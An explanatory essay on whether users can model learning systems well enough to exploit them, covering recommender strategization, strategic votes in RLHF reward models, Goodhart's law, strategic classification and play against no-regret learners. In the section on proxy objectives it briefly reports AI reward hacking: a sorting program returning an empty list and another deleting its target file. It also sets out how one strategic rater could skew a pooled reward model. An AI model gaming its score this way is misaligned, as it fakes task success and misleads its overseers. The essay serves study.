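# Can users model how an AI system learns well enough to exploit it?

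## What it means to exploit a system that learns from you

Many computer systems learn what to do from the people who use them. A music service picks songs based on what a listener has played, liked and skipped. Companies that build chatbots train them on people's ratings of their answers. Designers usually treat this input as sincere, so that a "like" means the person liked the thing. But people often know, at least roughly, that the system will learn from what they do, and someone who knows this can choose her input for its effect on the system. Whether people do this, and do it well, is a question for computer science, economics and psychology.

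A listener might skip a song that is a guilty pleasure because she suspects that, if she lets it play, the service will flood her with similar ones. Her skip misleads the service about whether she likes the song, though it reflects fairly accurately what she wants to hear next week. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) describe a Spotify user much like her in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, and they built a music player to test whether real listeners behave this way.

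### Predicting, gaming and steering

It is tempting to say that this listener "understands the algorithm". The phrase runs together several abilities that a person can have separately.

She may be able to predict the system's output, such as which of two songs the service would put higher in her queue. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction with social media feeds in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. Participants looked at a ranked feed, then guessed which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. Their guesses had no effect on the algorithm, so a good score is evidence only that they could predict its rankings.

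Or she may be able to game the current rule, meaning the mapping from inputs to outputs that a system applies at a given moment, before its next update. A loan applicant who learns what a bank's scoring formula rewards can tailor his application to score higher. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, and its standard form covers a single round in which the applicant submits and the formula decides. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a larger example. Some electricity markets set prices with a linear optimisation whose criteria everyone knows, so an owner of power plants or lines can shift prices in its own favour by choosing when to do maintenance. The energy company Enron did this legally, and it needed only a fixed formula, without having to teach the market anything.

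The listener who skips a song, by contrast, wants the service to behave differently next week, so she needs some idea of its learning procedure, the rule by which a system changes its behaviour in response to the data it receives. She needs to know, for example, whether a skip counts for more than a missing like, whether one skip is enough, and whether the service generalises from the song to the artist or to the whole genre. She could know exactly which songs will be in tomorrow's queue without knowing any of this.

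Conversely, someone who has heard that liking a few jazz tracks brings more jazz may steer a music service quite well without being able to guess a single title it will play. A trick that works against the current rule can also stop working at the next update, particularly if the designers retrain the system on data that the trick produced. So an experiment on one of these abilities is weak evidence about the other two.

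### The picture in the user's head

The listener relies on a mental model, an internal picture of a system that she uses to work out what it will do with a given input. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, trace the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time to anticipate events. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts. Its inputs and outputs are related in the same way as those of the tides, though it looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

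Two publications from 1983 brought the term "mental model" into modern use. In one of them, the book *Mental Models*, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by constructing such models. Cognitive scientists had until then assumed that people reason by the laws of symbolic logic, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to his theory. Johnson-Laird held that a model's structure corresponds, as far as possible, to the structure of what it represents, which is a stronger requirement than Craik's.

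In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguished among the target system (such as a calculator), the conceptual model that a designer or teacher creates to describe it accurately, and the mental model that a user actually has. He observed that the user's model is usually inaccurate but has to work. Norman watched experienced people do sums on several kinds of calculator. They pressed CLEAR repeatedly before each problem, even on machines that did not require it, because the extra presses took little effort and saved them from remembering which machines needed it. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people's ability to "run" them is severely limited.

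A mental model can therefore be useful even if it is wrong about the machinery. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls a person can master without knowing the thermodynamic cycle behind them. But the model must let the person work out how the system would react to a given action. Most informal beliefs about algorithms, which researchers call folk theories, cannot do this reliably. A memorised routine is not enough either. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the 1980s, contrasts the user who can mentally try out an action before taking it with the novice who has learned a string of commands by rote. Someone who copies a trick for resetting a video feed has learned a routine but may have no mental model.

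Norman's calculators always behaved the same way, but a learning system changes, so predicting its behavior takes an extra step. The listener has to imagine how her skip will change the rule and then what the changed rule will play. If people already struggle to run a mental model of a pocket calculator, there is some reason to doubt that they can do this many steps ahead. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), lists adaptiveness among the features of current AI systems that may make mental models harder to form.

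### What the system optimises, and who games it

A music service cannot observe whether a listener is glad to have it, so it optimises some combination of plays, likes and skips, which it can count. That combination is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that a system optimises in place of what its designer wants. The same gap between the measure and the goal exists wherever programs learn by maximising a numerical reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the reward is often better thought of as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition, because it is impractical to write down a reward that perfectly captures a complex real-world task.

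Goodhart's law describes what tends to go wrong. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the severity of the problem depends on how often the discrepancy between measure and goal takes extreme values. Pushing the measure further is useless for the goal in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form.

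Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail when a regulator has a true goal *G* but can act only on a proxy *M*. In the regressional variant, *M* is *G* plus noise, so selecting for high *M* also selects for favorable noise. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into an extreme region where the old relation between *M* and *G* no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the causal link between the two. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals causes the relation to collapse.

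Their simplest model of the adversarial case takes two lines:

$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad\qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The regulator's measure $M_R$ is its goal plus some error $X$. The agent sees which measure the regulator has chosen, then favours situations in which the product of its own goal and $X$ is large. If $X$ averages zero and is unrelated to the agent's goal, the agent's effort doesn't advance its goal by itself, because the product is also large when both factors are negative. But the regulator then selects for high $M_R$, which tends to remove the cases where $X$ is negative, so the remaining cases lean towards what the agent wanted.

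Incentives can also lead people to exploit a system. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Users of a recommendation service have a reason to care how it interprets their clicks, because those clicks affect what it recommends to them later.

Exploitation by users is often confused with a system gaming its own proxy, which can happen with no help from users. Manheim's paper cites several cases of the latter from a list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compiled. One program was supposed to sort a list and returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Another deleted the file that contained the target output. Their optimisation found the gap between the score and the intention without anyone feeding them misleading data. *Scaling Laws for Reward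 Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained against a learned stand-in for human judgement, uses "adversarial Goodhart" for this kind of behaviour, in which a trained model actively manipulates its proxy. The researchers did not think the models in their experiments were capable of it. For Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, the adversary is anyone whose goals differ from the regulator's.

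Deliberate exploitation and accidental training failure can look alike from outside. Suppose a chatbot's answers grow longer without getting better. Honest raters may have preferred informative answers, which happened to be long, so training rewarded length. Or some raters may have wanted long answers for their own reasons and voted for them regardless of quality. The designer needs a better measure in the first case, but in the second has to consider the raters' motives, since counting their votes more accurately would not help.

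### Naive and strategic users

Cen and colleagues formally define the difference between the sincere listener and the one who skips. A user and a platform interact for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the platform recommends an item $Z_t$ and the user responds with a behaviour $B_t$, such as "listen for 50 seconds and click like". She receives a payoff $U(Z_t, B_t)$. Her belief about the algorithm, $\mathcal{A}$, maps the whole history of recommendations and responses to the next recommendation.

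A naive user picks whatever behaviour gives her the most right now:

$$\pi^{\text{naive}}(Z_t) = \arg\max_{B}\; U(Z_t, B)$$

A strategic user picks a policy, a rule for responding to any recommendation, that gives her the highest expected total over all the rounds, supposing that the platform works as she believes:

$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

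Leaving $\mathcal{A}$ and $T$ out of the first formula amounts to assuming that a person would react to a given video in the same way whatever algorithm had served it. According to Cen and colleagues, recommendation algorithms typically rely on this assumption.

Their worked example is a cat video, to which we can attach invented numbers. Watching the video is worth 1 to the user and ignoring it is worth 0. She believes that if she watches, every later round will bring another cat video worth 1, and that if she ignores it, every later round will bring a mixture worth 2. Over $T$ rounds, watching yields $T$ and ignoring yields $2(T-1)$. With one round she should watch, and the strategic and naive policies are the same, as they always are when $T = 1$. With two rounds the choices are worth the same. With three or more she should ignore the video, even though she would enjoy it.

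The payoffs also show why users sacrifice less by distorting some signals than others. A listener who cuts a good song short misses the rest of it. Clicking "like" or "dislike" may not affect her enjoyment at all, so a strategic user can click whichever button she thinks will bring better songs.

The definition does not require $\mathcal{A}$ to be true. A user who thinks the app tracks viewing time will stop the cat video early. Another user with identical tastes, who thinks only likes count, will watch to the end and withhold the like. Both are strategic, though at least one is mistaken about the app. The definition covers a user's motive, not whether the plan works. To exploit a learning system, a user must have that motive, hold an accurate enough belief about how the system learns, and gain at the expense of the designer's aim or of other users.

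Two limits of the model matter for reading the experiments. First, it excludes one-shot gaming. The loan applicant has only one round, and the definition covers only influence on later rounds. (In a sense the cat-video user is also gaming a fixed rule, $\mathcal{A}$, but its input is her entire history, and she is trying to change the system's later behaviour.) Second, the model attaches a payoff to each item separately, so it cannot represent a taste for variety, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. That is a little awkward, since a listener who worries about getting too many similar songs may simply want variety.

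### Teaching or gaming

The listener's skip probably isn't bad for the service if the service wants her to enjoy the next month of music. She is teaching it something useful that an honest play would have hidden. Cen and colleagues take this view of most users, writing that their strategic behaviour aims to help the algorithm learn what they like. The loan applicant who pads his application is gaming the system, because he wants an approval that the bank would refuse if it knew the facts. Both people choose an input for its consequences, and the difference between teaching and gaming is whether the person and the designer share an aim.

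Input can do harm even when the aim is shared. A well-meaning user with a false belief about the algorithm can teach it the wrong thing. Even accurate teaching produces data that can mislead when used for something else. The listener meant her skip for the algorithm she believes she is dealing with. If the company replaces that algorithm, or uses her history to estimate how popular the song is, it will interpret the skip as dislike. Cen and colleagues warn that platforms can mislead themselves in this way, harming both themselves and their users.

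Researchers and designers have drawn three different conclusions. Some expect people to answer sincerely because a learning system is too hard to game to be worth trying. Others expect users to be strategic, and think a designer who assumes their input is sincere will learn the wrong things. A third group holds that users who model the learner supply better data than those who don't, so designers should want users to understand the system. The disagreement is partly about two factual questions: whether ordinary people can form a usable picture of how a system learns, and whether acting on it benefits them enough to justify the effort. The rest depends on how far the user and the designer want the same thing, which may differ between a system that picks playlists and one that decides on loans.

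## The case that users answer sincerely and the learner is hard to game

Designers of recommender systems usually infer that someone who skips a YouTube video did not want to watch it. This inference assumes that the algorithm behind a recommendation does not affect how people react to it. Critics call this the exogeneity assumption, because it treats behaviour as coming from outside the system. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe it as common among developers of systems that learn from their users, but argue that it rarely holds.

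The assumption that a skip depends only on the viewer and the video is very convenient because, if it holds, the skips a company recorded under last year's algorithm are still good evidence for designing next year's.

It also allows for careless or moody users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether people's ratings shift with their state while they work. A tired rater may give a poor label, but she would give the same label under any algorithm. So messy ratings alone don't show that anyone is gaming them.

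### The logistic preference model

Chatbot developers make a similar assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so as to agree with those comparisons, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the logistic, or Bradley-Terry, model:

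$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Solving for the gap gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so if the only data are votes on one pair, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds.

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that it estimates players' abilities from their matches, assuming that a player's ability is fixed and the result of any one game is partly chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or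 two and picked the better one, typically in 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random. They reported that the method worked even when raters didn't understand the algorithm.

That was a sensible way to treat contractors who had no stake in how a simulated robot moved. The formula is still used outside that setting. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical way to build a reward model, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) follows common practice in applying it to raters' stated preferences.

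The model assumes that each answer has a single score, that the rater's choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, and that she errs more often when the gap is small. The formula leaves out what happens to her vote afterwards. Chess ratings have the same limitation, so a player who loses on purpose to get easier opponents next month will look weak.

Sincere raters can violate the model's assumptions too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences sometimes run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that different raters want different things. It also cites a proof that, when raters differ, choices between pairs cannot reveal the mix of preferences behind them; raters must rank at least three answers to reveal it. Standard training also discards the raters' identities, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional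 Preference Learning*. A designer who sees a 60–40 split therefore can't tell whether all the raters were undecided, whether they formed two firm camps, or whether some of the 40% were lying.

### Why gaming may not be worth the trouble

None of this matters much if hardly anyone has reason to lie. Suppose a rater wants future versions of a chatbot to favour her politics. She has to work out which votes would move it that way, although she cannot see the learning procedure. Her votes then have to count for something among everyone else's. She has to care about a future chatbot while looking at two answers about pasta. And she has to put in more effort than honest voting would take. Gaming pays only if

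$$p \cdot G > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that changing her votes changes the chatbot as she wants, $G$ is what that change is worth to her, and $c$ is the extra effort.

Opacity and dilution both lower $p$, so neither has to be complete. If $p$ is one in 100,000 and a user would pay $500 for the result, the expected gain is half a cent, which would hardly justify even a minute of scheming.

The same inequality shows that the case is likely to fail for a listener who withholds a "like" to shape her own playlist, because she has a fairly high $p$, gets the benefit herself, and spends almost no effort.

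### One vote among many

The dilution argument is the easiest of these to check with numbers. Suppose 60% of sincere raters prefer answer A to answer B, and one hostile rater always votes for B.

| Votes on the pair | A's expected share | Fitted gap $r_A - r_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 60% | 0.405 |
| 1% hostile | 59.4% | 0.381 |
| 3 of 10 hostile | 42% | −0.32 |

With 1% of the votes, the hostile rater narrows the gap slightly, but A still wins. She would put B ahead only if her share $s$ exceeded one sixth, the point at which A's share, $0.6(1-s)$, drops to one half.

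Economists have proved theorems based on the same intuition. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) studies markets in which participants treat prices as beyond their influence, and proposes a standard under which telling the truth is approximately optimal in a large enough market. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) builds on procedures in which each person's influence vanishes as the population grows. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lying can raise a person's expected payoff by only about 1%. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) describes a differentially private procedure that pays no one and becomes truthful as the number of players grows.

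An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee, but a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues implies a rougher bound. They prove that, with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, the logistic model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another. A rater with 1% of the votes can move any answer's Borda count by at most one percentage point, so two answers more than two points apart will keep their order however she votes.

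*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) observes, however, that a player who gains very little by lying also gains very little by telling the truth. Dilution gives the rater no reason to read the answers carefully, so she may well click at random. If she does answer sincerely, it must be because of habit, pay or conscience. Random clicks do less harm than hostile ones. If 1% of the votes in the example were coin flips, the gap would be 0.401, and on average coin flips can shrink a gap but never reverse it.

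### Where dilution fails

The last row of the table has only ten votes, three of them hostile. On average, the seven sincere voters give A 4.2 of the ten votes, so the reward model now scores B higher. This matters because RLHF data has few comparisons per answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts it with chess, which has far more games than players. RLHF has roughly as many answers as comparisons, and each comparison involves two answers, so the average answer appears in only about two comparisons.

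Reward models generalise from votes on similar answers, so a hostile rater's influence depends on their share of the votes on answers like the one being scored. That share is probably tiny for pasta recipes and could be large for a rare disease or a local election.

Dilution also offers little protection when the margin is small. If only 51% of sincere raters prefer A, a hostile share of 2% is enough to reverse the result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found a striking case on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by applying the logistic model to users' votes. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two in a dataset of some 50,000, changed which chatbot came first. They had to search the complete data for the most influential votes, which no voter could do in advance, so this shows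 how fragile a close ranking is and not how easily a voter could game it. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller benchmark, held up better, which they attribute to its expert raters and carefully written questions. (Attacks that inject votes into real feedback systems are a separate matter.)

A more basic failure comes from the way reward models share information between answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method for pooling raters with different tastes. It proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value the method could have delivered to the group, even with plentiful data. This rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to like a feature that no rater, including her, cares about. Suppose answers favouring her politics happen to use more bullet points. By voting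 as if she loved bullet points, she can pull the chatbot towards those answers, and nobody else's votes counteract hers. The table missed this because it considered one pair at a time. The result is a worst case for one method, and the rater needs to know which features the reward model uses, so the designer is protected only if she doesn't know them.

Dilution doesn't apply to a system that learns separately about each user, since a listener supplies all the data about her own taste. Dilution is also weak when there are few raters. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors for several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, so one contractor could have supplied a large part of the data a robot learned from.

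### Can users see how the system learns?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule that combines their votes. Whether they can understand it is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot between systems. Someone rating a chatbot sees two answers but not the other votes or the fitted scores, and if the chatbot changes months later, she can't tell whether her votes contributed. A listener on a music service gets faster feedback, because she can skip a song tonight and check tomorrow whether her queue has changed.

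The feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues tests whether people can predict the current rule, which is part of the opacity claim. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues tests exogeneity more directly. They played every participant songs drawn at random from the same pool and varied only what they told people about the algorithm and about whether it would make recommendations for them. If exogeneity held, the groups should have behaved alike, but they did not. Because the researchers told some participants which signals counted, the experiment can't show whether people would have worked this out for themselves. The researchers also left open whether strategic listening gets people better music. To settle that, an experimenter has to let people watch a program learn, choose what to feed it, and keep whatever they gain. Experiments in which people play games against learning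 programs come closest to this.

Even when users can't see how an algorithm works, they may not behave sincerely, because they also act on false theories about it. Secrecy may also be hard to maintain. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry imagine that Facebook notices people using the "like" button strategically and switches to tracking how long they spend on each post. Users then find out and start to scroll strategically. Cen et al. also don't expect a platform to solve the problem by waiting before it uses new data, because they think users consider how a platform uses their behaviour without much regard for when it does so.

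### Attention and effort

A naive user, as defined earlier, chooses whatever is best for her right now. This is plausible for a contractor who spends four seconds on each pair and will never use the product, but less plausible for a listener who will keep listening to the playlist.

The effort of gaming a system seems a better safeguard, and Cen, Ilyas and Mądry include it in their model as a penalty, $\lambda$, for departing from naive behaviour. In their main example, a service sorts films into horror and comedy and treats each user as liking one kind or both. A user who likes only horror films can do no better than click sincerely. If she also likes a few comedies, sincere clicks lead the service to treat her as liking both kinds equally, and it fills half her feed with comedy.

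An invented example shows how much effort it would take to deter her from clicking strategically. She enjoys 80% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies, and each film she enjoys is worth one point. If she clicks sincerely, she averages 0.5 points per recommendation. If she ignores every comedy, the service learns to show her 99% horror, and she averages 0.79. She then has to ignore a comedy she would have liked only once in 500 recommendations. To keep her sincere, the effort of ignoring that one comedy would have to outweigh the value of about 146 films she enjoys.

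So the effort of carrying out a plan does little to deter users here. In the model, however, the user knows exactly how the service works without having to learn it, which its designers admit is a strong assumption. A real user would have to discover that the service sorts films this way and that a few clicks on comedies can change her category. That could take weeks of experimenting, which most people won't do for a slightly better film feed. They may not need to, though, if someone else has already found the trick and posted it online.

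## The case that users are strategic, and what they could gain

A user who reads about a trick online doesn't have to spend weeks discovering it. Game theorists and computer scientists have worked out how much she could then gain. Their answers depend heavily on whether the system keeps learning, how fast it learns and what other users do. They nearly always assume that she knows how the system works.

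### Gaming a fixed rule

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might consider the number of books at home when choosing applicants. Parents who find this out can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody will read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

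Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each application. Contestant sees the rule and may change the true application $x$ into another one, $y$, at a cost $c(x,y)$. Contestant picks the $y$ that maximises

$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

while Jury wants its decision to match what the original application deserved. The step from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant fakes only if the cheapest acceptable application costs less than 2.

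An invented exam shows what the candidates and the designer can each achieve. Candidates with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1 to every candidate, and each point of faking subtracts 0.1, so nobody will fake more than ten points. Someone who needs exactly ten breaks even, and we assume she fakes. If the designer sets the pass mark at 50, everyone from 40 to 49 fakes and passes. A designer who foresees this sets the mark at 60, so that only candidates who deserve to pass will reach it.

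| True score | Mark 50, all honest | Mark 50, candidates fake | Mark 60, candidates fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | fails | fails | fails |
| 45 | fails | passes, pays 0.5 | fails |
| 55 | passes | passes | passes, pays 0.5 |
| 65 | passes | passes | passes |

With the pass mark at 60, the same people pass as would pass at 50 if nobody faked. But candidates with true scores from 50 to 59 have to fake to get the pass they deserve. If their scores are whole numbers and evenly spread, they give up 0.55 on average to do so, more than half of what passing is worth to them. A candidate with a true score of 55 who doesn't realise that everyone else is faking will fail.

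So if the designer anticipates the faking, candidates as a group gain nothing from it. But the designer has to know what faking costs. Suppose some candidates can afford a tutor who halves the cost to 0.05 a point. They can then fake 20 points, so a mark of 60 admits those with a true score of at least 40. Raising the mark to 70 would keep out tutored candidates with true scores below 50, but would also fail everyone without a tutor whose true score is between 50 and 59.

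Even a designer who knows all the costs may not be able to work out the best rule. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the exam, where the cost depends only on the difference between a value for the new application and a value for the old one. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar conjecture, a designer cannot always efficiently find even a rule that no small change would improve.

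Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the rule secret a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.

### Moving first against a learner

In the exam, the designer is a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to an action first and benefits because the other player adapts to it. When the system is the one that adapts, the user can be the leader.

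A hypothetical shop uses a program that sets a separate price for each customer every week and learns from what she buys. One product is worth \$10 to one customer, costs the shop nothing to supply, and sells for either \$8 or \$4. If she buys whether the price is \$8 or \$4, the program learns to charge her \$8 and she gains \$2 a week. If she never buys at \$8, it learns to charge her \$4 and she gains \$6 a week.

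Each refusal costs her the \$2 she would have gained by paying up. If the program takes five weeks to come down, she loses \$10 and makes it back in the third week of low prices. This is strategic teaching: giving up gains now to shape how a learning opponent will behave later. It is also exploitation in the full sense, since the shop ends up with \$4 a week where it could have had \$8. (It would fail if the program set one price for thousands of customers, for the reasons of dilution already described.)

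The \$6 is this game's Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing first when the other player responds with whatever is best for itself.

To say how much a user can count on, theorists need a description of the learner that doesn't depend on the details of its code. They usually describe it by its regret, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout:

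$$\text{Regret} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i_t,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is what action $i$ would have earned in round $t$, and $i_t$ is the action the learner took. If the shop earned \$350 from the shopper over 100 weeks and would have earned \$400 by always charging \$4, its regret is \$50. A "no-regret" learner can have some regret, but its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

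Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an informed player can get as close as she likes to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, given enough rounds. They assume only that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions would always match or beat. The informed player adjusts her ideal commitment slightly, so that the learner strictly prefers the response she wants. Every other response then gives the learner a payoff that is lower by at least some fixed amount. A no-regret learner can choose those responses in only a vanishing share of rounds, because otherwise its regret would grow too fast. The informed player has to know the learner's payoffs, but not which algorithm it uses.

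The result generalises earlier work by Braverman and others on auctions in which a seller faces a buyer who bids using a learning program. In that setting, the seller can always earn at least as much as in the best one-off auction.

### Getting more than a leader's share

Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which the player can't get noticeably more than the Stackelberg value. One is when the learner has only two actions, as in the shopper's case, so she can't get noticeably more than \$6 a week. Another is a constant-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The Stackelberg value there is what the player would get against a competent opponent who wasn't learning, so understanding the learner gains her very little, if anything. For example, *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) analyzes matching pennies, a simple constant-sum game, where one kind of surplus can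 grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

The remaining case is a learner with a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret. This guarantee is easiest to understand from a game in which the learner lacks it. Deng and colleagues constructed the game below, shown with one of their parameters set to 0.1. The informed player chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell gives the informed player's payoff, then the learner's.

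| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

She gets a positive payoff only when she plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and she loses 2. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

Now suppose the learner is mean-based, meaning it nearly always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Several popular algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights, work like this. She plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

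During the first half the learner plays Left, and she gets nothing. By round 500, Left has a running total of 50, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. Once she switches to Bottom, Left loses a point a round and falls level with Right after 50 rounds. Mid gains a point a round but catches up only at the end. So the learner plays Right for about 450 rounds, and she collects about 900 points from a game whose Stackelberg value is zero.

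The learner finishes with a total of about zero. Its best single action would also have earned zero, so it has almost no regret by the ordinary measure. Swap regret is a stricter test. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Replacing Right with Mid would have earned it 450 points more. A learner with low swap regret can't make a mistake like this for long, so the other player can't earn more than her Stackelberg value against it. Designers can build such learners by using a known method to convert ordinary no-regret algorithms. The protection is partial, because a patient player who commits to a strategy still gets her Stackelberg value.

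The trick also requires her to know roughly when the game will end. If the game unexpectedly continued after round 1,000, she could keep her winnings by playing Top slightly more often than Bottom. But to repeat the trick, she would have to make Left attractive again, which would take 4,500 rounds of Top at a loss of 2 points each.

Deng and colleagues show that the best plan against a mean-based learner is to steer its running totals along the most profitable path. They left open how to compute that path. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) reports that planning against online learners is computationally intractable.

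### Who leads depends on who updates faster

The shopper can lead because she sticks to her policy while the program adjusts to it. If the shop changed its prices once a year and she reconsidered her policy every week, she would be the one adjusting. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) builds a general theory on this difference in how often each side adjusts.

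A designer is called "proactive" if she updates her rule more slowly than users change their behaviour, and "reactive" if she updates it faster. For example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers should write emails that get past the current filter. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters, and they should write the emails that will do best against the filter retrained on them.

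Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, play settles at the outcome where the side that adapts more slowly leads and the other side responds. They cite the real example of ride-share drivers who sometimes logged off together so that the pricing algorithm registered a shortage, then logged back on once fares had surged.

In some standard models, letting users lead benefits the designer as well as the users. Suppose a designer predicts an outcome by multiplying a measured trait by a weight. The trait has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people can inflate it by up to 2 units. The correct weight is 1 when no one inflates the trait. If everyone inflates it by $\mu$, the designer's best weight is $1/(1+\mu^2)$.

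A designer who commits to a weight gives everyone a reason to inflate the trait by the full 2 units, because every unit raises their prediction. Her best weight is then 0.2, and the faking raises each prediction by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If she keeps refitting instead, people do better to inflate by just 1 unit, because they know that if they overdo it, she will stop trusting the trait. The weight settles at 0.5, and their predictions rise by 0.5. Her error, excluding unavoidable noise, falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

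A weakness of this model is that its formula has no constant term. Everybody inflates by the same amount, so a designer who added a constant could subtract the inflation. That fix wouldn't work in the second model that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, where only people who deserve rejection fake. In that model too, they prove that neither side does worse when users lead. In their simulations, the advantage was clear when people could fake a lot, but disappeared when they could fake only a little or when most of them deserved acceptance.

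All of this treats the users' behaviour as one joint choice. A single driver who logs off won't cause a surge. She would also do better by staying online and collecting the higher fares while the others log off, so the drivers need a way to hold each other to the plan.

### Lying to one's own agent

People increasingly use software to compete on their behalf. An advertiser, for example, tells a bidding program what a click is worth to her, and the program then bids in thousands of auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that she can often do better by misreporting that value, even though the program is designed to get her the best result.

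In one of their examples, two firms make the same product, and each firm's program decides how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 0.5 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully, each program settles at an output of 1/6, and each firm earns a profit of 1/36.

Suppose firm 1 tells its program that a unit costs only 0.375. The program then produces too much for the true cost, which by itself hurts firm 1. But the other firm's program responds to the lower price by cutting its output, and firm 1's profit rises 12.5%, to 1/32. This equals the profit of a Stackelberg leader, because the false report commits firm 1 to a higher output. Firm 2's profit falls 44%, to 1/64.

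Firm 2 can do the same. The two firms end up reporting a cost of 0.4, and each earns 1/50, or 28% less than if both had told the truth. Customers benefit from the lower price.

In one of the other games that Kolumbus and Nisan study, though, the players' false reports leave both better off than honesty would. In another, a variant of matching pennies, one player can raise her payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 if only she lies, but when both players lie as well as they can, each gets the same payoff as if both had been honest.

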